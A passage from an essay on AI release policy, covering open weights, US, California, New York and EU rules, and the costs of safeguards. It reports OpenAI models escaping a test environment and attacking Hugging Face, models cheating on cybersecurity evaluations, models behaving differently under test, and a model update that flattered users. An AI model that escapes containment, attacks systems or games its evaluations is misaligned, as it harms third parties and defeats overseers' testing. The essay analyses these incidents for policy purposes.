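All of this depends on the developer running the model. Some companies instead publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy without an account, so the developer can't vet users, keep a log or cut anyone off. Filters that the developer runs around its own service don't come with the weights, and users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. If someone finds a serious problem, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one the way Cruise could recall its 950 cars.

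Publishing the weights lets dangerous users use the model in every setting, permanently. This rules out a split policy of permitting use in some settings and refusing it in others, so the choice is again between permitting and refusing it everywhere. The hardest-setting standard is most persuasive when one policy must cover every setting, which is also why a city sets one limit for soot.

Open-weight models also limit what tiered access to other models can achieve. In 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones, and it has since measured narrower gaps. If the 6-to-10-month gap held for cyberattack capability, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between about March and July 2027. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps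 in capability. Even so, restricting a model probably delays wide access to its abilities by months, and defenders would have to use that time to repair their systems.

Open weights can make a limited permission for professional use easier to manage. A hospital that has tested a particular version on Somali discharge instructions can keep running exactly that version, whereas a developer may change or retire a model the hospital uses over the internet. The hospital can also keep patients' words on its own computers. A rule against publishing weights would protect against the most dangerous user, but it would also take these advantages away from such hospitals unless it applied only to models above some level of dangerous capability.

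### Government gates

American federal policy applies something close to the hardest-setting standard, but without a published test. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

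Access resumed on 1 July, after 19 days in which nobody could use the models because of a concern about the most serious misuse. Even people who wanted help with a spreadsheet lost access. The hardest-setting standard requires this when a system fails, but a standard also has to specify what counts as failing, and the government hadn't done so. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

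California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state doesn't set a pass mark or approve models before release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published safety frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

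These laws let the company decide whether to release a model, although a company that publicly promises a test and then skips it may be breaking the law. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for European rules, so the laws also reflect the companies' view of which harms matter most. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model contributed to 500 suicides in separate incidents, none of those incidents would come near that threshold.

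The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, so a risk can qualify partly because of a model's reach. That could cover a modest harm repeated across millions of conversations, but the code of practice gives its four named risks the most attention. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It regulates how companies run the service and doesn't require them to pass a test before releasing a model.

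Governments have rules that apply before a model's release to prevent catastrophes, but they mostly rely on lawsuits after release to deal with harm to individuals. Lawsuits can compensate families and give companies a reason to be careful, but they work slowly, and only when someone connects the harm to the model and can afford to sue.

### What worst-case gates cost

Safeguards designed to stop attackers also stop defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it ran into the guardrails of leading American models and turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The victim of an attack needs to ask many of the same questions as the attacker, so a safeguard based only on the questions can't easily distinguish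 between the two.

The attack also showed a limit of safety checks at release, since the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing. This supports OpenAI's rule that Critical-level safeguards must apply during development, but the company had classed GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, only as High. Critics told Fortune (2026) that if the episode didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how its threshold worked.

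Safeguards can also hurt researchers and patients. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even at that rate, nearly all of the people affected could be innocent. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Out of 10,000 sessions, they would interrupt 400, and at most one of those would be malicious. The other 399 might include a microbiologist working on a vaccine or someone with a rare infection who wants to understand it.

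Supporters of worst-case gates can fairly reply that the two kinds of loss differ greatly in size. Most people whose session triggers a safeguard get an answer from a slightly weaker model, while a successful attack could kill thousands. Developers can also reduce the loss to ordinary users over time. Anthropic has since revised the biology safeguards to cut false alarms substantially, according to its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*. Approved defenders can get a version with fewer restrictions.

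Vetted access works better for institutions than for individuals. A bank's security department can apply, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not qualify, and a patient certainly won't. Approval also has to come before an emergency. Hugging Face needed help during an attack, when it had no time to be vetted. Developers could approve hospitals, utilities and software maintainers in advance, and run an urgent channel for victims.

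The complaint about secret criteria is harder to answer. If a government can withdraw a model without publishing its reasons, the developer doesn't know what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether the decision was about safety or the administration's quarrel with the company. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train for published test questions and attackers might learn from them. But driving examiners publish what they mark and keep the route to themselves. A government could similarly publish which capabilities concern it, how strong the evidence must be, who decides and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the test itself confidential.

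### How far interpreting, pharmacy and driving carry over

For most uses of a frontier model, as for interpreting, it matters what people would have had otherwise. A tenant with no lawyer and a distressed person awake at three in the morning are in a similar position to the patient with no interpreter, and a model worse than a professional may still help them. Like the courts' translation app, it may also do more harm than nothing if a confident wrong answer stops them from seeking help. For dangerous users, the baseline is less stable because it consists largely of other AI models, so each release makes the next one look less risky by comparison.

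Leakage is a problem for frontier models, as it was in pharmacy, but far less of it is tolerable. The invented hospital's limit was 18% of critical encounters when a critical harm counted ten times as much as a routine one. For a catastrophe that counts 10,000 times as much, the limit falls to 0.018%, or fewer than one in 5,000. So while a hospital might rely on a notice beside the tablet, a developer can't rely on users' promises to stay within the terms.

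Wisconsin makes a pharmacy retest its dispensing machine after a software upgrade. Frontier developers do something similar for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But a new model could be worse at talking to someone who is suicidal without being more capable, as OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users showed. A retest triggered by increased capability would miss this, so developers need to test how a model treats vulnerable users with every update that changes its responses.

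The pharmacy's audit is less trustworthy when applied to a frontier model, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a barcode reader works the same way whether or not a pharmacist is watching. According to Axios, the British institute reported in July that every model it had tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations by doing things that were out of bounds or explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on whether the model behaves differently in evaluations. Testers therefore can't assume that good behaviour during 2,500 audited checks will continue afterwards, and they need to compare the results with a sample of real use.

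Self-driving cars provide the best example of how to report that use. Waymo publishes injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, and developers could publish comparable results for teenagers, people in crisis and speakers of less common languages. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates were a start. They gave the size of two such groups but not the number of people who came to harm, which is much harder to find out. A crash leaves an injured person and a police report at a known place, but someone who stops taking their medicine after talking to a chatbot may never tell anyone. To find such cases, a developer would have to work with clinics and coroners, or read more private conversations than many users would accept.
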